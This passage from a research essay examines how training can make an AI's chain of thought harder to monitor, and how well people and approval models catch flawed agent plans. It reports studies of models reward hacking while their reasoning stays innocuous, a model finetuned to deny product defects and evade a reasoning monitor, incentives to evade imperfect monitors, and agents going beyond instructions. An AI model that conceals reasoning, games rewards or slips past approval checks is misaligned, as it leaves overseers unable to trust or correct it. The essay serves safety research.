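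If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, then the shortcuts it didn't mention increased from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a drop of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

Several things may explain why Google found a clear loss and OpenAI did not. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which a model is most likely to mention in its chain of thought. The model could presumably still earn points for a shortcut that the grader missed, so the reward for its output conflicted with the penalty on its reasoning. As Yan and Hewitt note, Kaufmann and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that this kind of conflict can make reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's graders, by contrast, gave similar scores with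 or without the reasoning.

The companies also measured different things. Google tracked one particular behaviour and whether the model mentioned it, while OpenAI relied largely on a broad score that a narrow change might not affect. The models may also differ in how soon they adapt to a penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini models, even weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, and that ability might help them adapt sooner. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic's 8% doesn't help, because the share of reasoning a grader can see is a poor guide to how much the grader's scores depend on that reasoning.

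### Losing readability without scoring the reasoning

Redwood Research thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing these accidents, since other causes may do more damage. For example, training on the final output also changes the reasoning, because RL adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt and the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. According to Yan and Hewitt, Drori and colleagues (2025) found that shared weights alone can make the reasoning less readable when the reward depends only on the output. If a grader penalizes plans that mention a cheap but doubtful supplier, the model may learn to avoid the subject in its reasoning too.

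OpenAI describes a related effect, in which a model may reach a high-scoring answer more easily if it avoids lines of thought that sometimes end in a low-scoring one. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising a model's outputs during training can make its reasoning less open on tasks it never trained on.

Yan and Hewitt studied the effect of wrong rewards by training each of three open models on three tasks. In one, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured choosing the one from Gemini. In the third, the instructions asked for a correct program, but the model earned the reward only if its program passed some of the tests and failed others. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies of each model on the correct reward. No grader scored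 the reasoning in either case.

The models learned the wrong behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the copies. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases, and the average g-mean² on the intervention measure was 0.13. The models mostly kept reasoning about the task in their instructions while their outputs followed the reward. A stronger monitor raised the score by only 0.09, because the information it needed wasn't in the reasoning. When the researchers removed the word limit from the instructions, so that nothing in them contradicted the reward, monitorability stayed low for two of the three models.

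These rewards were far more perverse than a company would knowingly use, and the tasks were short. But the result casts doubt on the hope that a model will mention what it is doing as long as nobody punishes it for saying so. A lidar agent rewarded only for low cost might keep writing conscientiously about eye safety while its designs became less safe, and an overseer who read only its reasoning would be reassured.

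Reasoning can also mislead by persuading. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for finishing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Let $g$ be the extra reward for breaking the rule, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $c$ the penalty. Breaking the rule pays whenever

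$$g>p\,c.$$

With $g=1$ and $c=10$, the monitor has to catch at least one violation in ten. Training can teach the agent to evade the monitor, which lowers $p$, so more training may make the agent less safe. Baum argues that the same incentives favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. An agent that convinces itself a rule doesn't apply will score better than one that takes the rule as evidence of what people want. An overseer could understand every word of such reasoning and find the case for the plan plausible. We can't tell from this analysis of incentives how often agents reason this way.

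A KL penalty, a standard safeguard in RL, may add to the problem by making a model's reasoning less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, came to suspect this after comparing two runs. They told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to exploit them during RL anyway. The effect on reasoning would make sense if the penalty kept the reasoning close to the innocent text the model wrote before RL, while the reward was strong enough to change its actions. The team describes its work as a small set of follow-up experiments.

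Pressure to be brief is a more ordinary cause of less readable reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning, as companies do to save money. On a scale from 0 to 4 based on Emmons and colleagues' legibility and coverage, the average for a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The loss is modest, but the training was short and wasn't intended to hide anything.

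### Finetuning can do it too

The causes described so far all involve RL, but Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) found that imitation training alone can also make a model's reasoning less readable. They finetuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and said that the model would face shutdown if the monitor caught it. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and the researchers used no RL on the chain of thought.

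When Anwar and colleagues reproduced this training, the resulting model denied a defect in 55.6% of cases where one existed, compared with 0.7% for the original model. A monitor that read its reasoning caught only 39.5% of the denials. The model had apparently connected facts about its situation and acted on them. Tice and colleagues showed that stories about AIs can affect how a model behaves, and Anwar and colleagues' result suggests that documents about oversight can affect how openly it reasons.

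Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes finetunes new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit unreadable reasoning that was caused several generations earlier. A commenter added that finetuning on chains of thought might be harmful even if the older model was perfectly open, because it could teach the new model that reasoning should look nice, but was unsure how much this matters in practice.

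Training stages other than RL could strongly affect whether some models' reasoning stays readable. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and finetuning, not from RL. The result surprised the team, which cautioned that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. If readability follows the same pattern, a developer who protects the chain of thought only during RL will miss the stages that affect it most.

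### Training a model to reason more openly

The simplest way to make reasoning more informative is to reward a model whenever a monitor predicts its behaviour correctly. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier work found that this brought only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no result carries little information about what the model should change. The method also requires developers to know in advance what the monitor should look for.

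Yan and Hewitt tried to get a model to state what it was being rewarded for. They first ran ordinary RL with the faulty reward and saved attempts along the way, then showed another language model a selection of outputs with their scores and asked it for eight guesses about what the reward favoured. To choose between the guesses, they put each one into the original model's prompt and kept the one that raised the model's score the most. One result was that high rewards went to answers that exceeded the word limit.

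Next they restarted RL from the original model. They included the description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but trained on every attempt as if the description had not been there. The model therefore learned to bring up the reward's real target without prompting. The monitor flagged 85% of the cases, up from 18%, and average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The method mostly made the hacking visible, since the models still hacked 79% of the time.

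It also produced false alarms. Some models trained on the correct reward came to describe it in ways that the monitor flagged as suspicious, especially when the task was comparing responses. The description may be more useful to the developer than to the monitor, because a developer who read that the reward favoured Gemini's responses regardless of quality could fix the reward.

Anwar and colleagues' method doesn't need a reward for the task at all. They train the model so that its reasoning carries as much information as possible about its output. For one prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for the $i$-th attempt is

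$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose the lidar agent writes two chains of thought, and that a certain plan has a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the first chain earns $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47, before the division by length. If the plan were equally likely after both, the chain would earn nothing, because reading it wouldn't help anyone predict the plan.

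A model could cheat by inventing a code in which harmless words stand for particular plans. To discourage this, the researchers limit how much the model's output after a given chain of thought can differ from what the original model would have written after the same chain. This means the words have to keep roughly their original meaning. Training also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of the chains to focus on the rest.

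They tested the method on the model that had learned from the invented documents and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor.

| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen: programs that pass held-back tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
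| Qwen: false alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: defects it denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Without the limit on changes of meaning, the monitor caught 54.5% of the Qwen model's cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of its other programs. Multiplying the share of cheating caught by the share of other programs that raised no false alarm gives this version a score of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the version with the limit. But only 20.7% of its programs passed the held-back tests, so the version with the limit would be more useful to an overseer who wants working code.

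The models also behaved better, although no part of the reward was for honesty or correct programs. According to the researchers, this kind of training can lead a model either to reveal its existing strategy or to switch to one that comes with more informative reasoning. Their tests suggest that the Qwen model mostly switched. An overseer would welcome either result, but a developer who wanted only to observe a model would find that the training had changed its behavior.

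For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which this training did not include, it recovered only 24%. The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it raised a small monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a model would respond safely from 60.5% to 70.2%.

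All of these were controlled experiments, mostly on models that the researchers had first made worse. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would last through another round of RL, or whether it would help with a failure that arose naturally in a stronger agent.

Reasoning that becomes more informative can also become longer. On a set of ethical questions, chains of thought grew from about 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains with at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error, and those passages made up a smaller part of the text than before. A monitoring model can easily read the extra sentences, but a person with a queue of lidar plans to approve may not get to the passages that affect the answer.

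## What people catch when they approve an agent's plans

All five views assume that an overseer can tell good plans from bad ones, though some depend on this more than others. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people flawed plans and flawed work to review, and companies have begun to publish data on what users of their agents approve.

### Trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. It wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each step into an action in a simulation. Three of the six original plans had flaws. Participants were split into four groups with different powers.

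| What participants could do | Average plan quality, from 1 to 5 | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Only watch | 3.8 | 54% |
| Approve or correct each action | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The overall differences in correct results weren't statistically significant, and editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Editing lowered the quality of the three sound plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It helped with the currency plan, which put two transactions into a step that could carry out only one. The original plan never gave a correct result, but the groups that could edit it got one 10% to 13% of the time. Checking each action helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised correct results there from about 5% to over 20%.

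The researchers also asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Averaged over the two groups that couldn't edit, people trusted sound and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time, so whether they trusted a plan didn't indicate whether it was flawed. The groups that could edit did no better overall.

This measure is a little harsh, because the flawed credit card plan still led to the correct result 78% of the time when the assistant worked alone. But the currency plan always failed, and in the two groups that couldn't edit it, only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. A newer model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though the rest might be harder to spot.

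### Missing errors with confidence

Programmers have similar trouble with finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks supplied with each task, but participants were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

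Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Those with more Python skill did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Seeing the agent fail openly seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after an obvious failure and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though these samples are small. Reviewing a plan may be even harder, because there is no code to run yet.

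*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web-browsing agent that lets people edit its plan before it starts. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the team's three studies had only 12 participants.

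People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This casts some doubt on process-based supervision, in which the overseer judges whether the steps are reasonable.

More pointed questions may help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought that considering what would happen if a step changed was more helpful, but it worked less well. An overseer reviewing a lidar plan might ask what it assumes about a supplier's test results.

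### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Users also seem to take plans more seriously than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Claude presents a plan before it starts work, while its permission requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. However, the 39% doesn't show that users reject the right plans, since someone may send back a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

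Permission requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

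As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is reasonable when a user can undo a mistake, but a user can't unsend an email by interrupting the agent afterward.

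*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from outside Anthropic, contains almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted or objected on about half of turns. Hard interruptions occurred on only 4.5% of turns, and the other objections came after the agent had finished a turn, so much of this oversight concerned results rather than plans. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported.

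### When a model approves instead

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic compared this model with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the model caught 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%.

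The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the model allowed. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the model alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also more common under manual approval, at 6.3% of sessions compared with 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

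The model does less well when an action is related to what the user wanted. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, someone who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

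The approving model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

Referring difficult cases to people doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven to the user, but people then blocked only 53.9% of them.

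A third group set rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Some were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving one wasn't always a mistake.

### One request through a coding agent

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to stop a lidar's software from mistaking raindrops for obstacles. In Claude Code's plan mode, the scaffold lets the model read and explore but normally stops it from editing the code until the user approves a plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar agent whose plans have seven sections, including the files to change, the steps, the tests and the risks. If the engineer's agent lists risks in its plan, it may do so because the scaffold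 prompted the model for them.

Pretraining probably supplies most of the technical content, such as how rain scatters laser light and how engineers usually filter out noise. RL probably has more effect on how the agent searches the code, when it stops looking and which fixes it expects to work. If RL rewarded only passing tests, as it mostly did for Poolside's models, the agent may choose a filter that passes the existing tests over one that still detects a thin cable in the rain. This division is an inference. The engineer reading the plan can't tell which training stage produced which line.

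The agent may also depart from the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software problems. The usual scaffold includes instructions to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and test the patch. Without these instructions, the models used workflows they had learned in training and solved fewer problems. The study doesn't separate pretraining from RL. With the instructions, the models still skipped or reordered steps, because nothing enforced the plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped reproducing the bug.

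Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures. Some developers similarly have the agent refer back to an approved plan at each step, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). An engineer who approved the rain plan because it included a test with a thin cable should still check that the agent ran the test.

### When approval becomes a reward

So far, the engineer's answer has only determined whether the plan goes ahead. The company could also save the plan and the answer, and later train the model to write plans that users approve. Baumann and colleagues suggest that ratings of whole sessions could help train reward models. The flagged sessions in Anthropic's safety comparison came from accounts that let the company train on their data, but Anthropic doesn't describe using approvals as a reward.

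Suppose the agent leaves out a warning about thin cables in 10% of its rain plans. Users approve 95% of the plans without the warning and 80% of those with it, because the warning makes them hesitate. If the agent can carry out only the plans users approve, 11.7% of those plans lack the warning.

If the company instead uses approval as a reward, with the usual penalty $\tau$ for moving away from the original model, the policy that maximizes the objective is

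$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $r(y)$ is the chance that users approve plan $y$. With $\tau=0.05$, the odds of leaving out the warning rise by a factor of $e^{0.15/0.05}$, or about 20. The agent then leaves it out of 69% of its plans. The approval rate rises from 81.5% to 90%, so the company would think the agent had improved.

Finetuning on approved plans has a milder effect. A perfect imitator would leave out the warning 11.7% of the time after one round. But if the company repeated this with ten generations of the model, and users didn't change, the figure would reach 38%.

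In He's study, participants who couldn't edit plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often. If a company had used their trust as a reward, training would have favoured anything that made a plan look trustworthy, without favouring sound plans overall. Claude Code's users may be better judges, but nobody has published how often they reject bad plans.

The safety argument for requiring approval depends on how often the agent proposes something bad and how often the overseer misses it. A company can measure both before release. Once the company trains the agent on the overseer's verdicts, those measurements no longer apply, because the new plans will increasingly be ones that the overseer misjudges. The company would have to test again after each round of training, preferably with reviewers whose verdicts it never trains on. The same is true when the overseer is a model that approves actions.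 Hiding the agent's explanations from that model prevents the agent from persuading it by argument, but RL could still find actions that the model wrongly classifies as authorized by the user.

The timing of the user's verdict also matters. A user's answer to a proposed plan could serve as the approval in MONA, but users rate the whole session after seeing results. If the rain filter passes its tests and nobody notices the missing cable, that rating rewards the plan that caused the problem. A company that combined both kinds of feedback into one reward would lose the protection of Karnofsky's rule, even if a user had approved every plan in advance.
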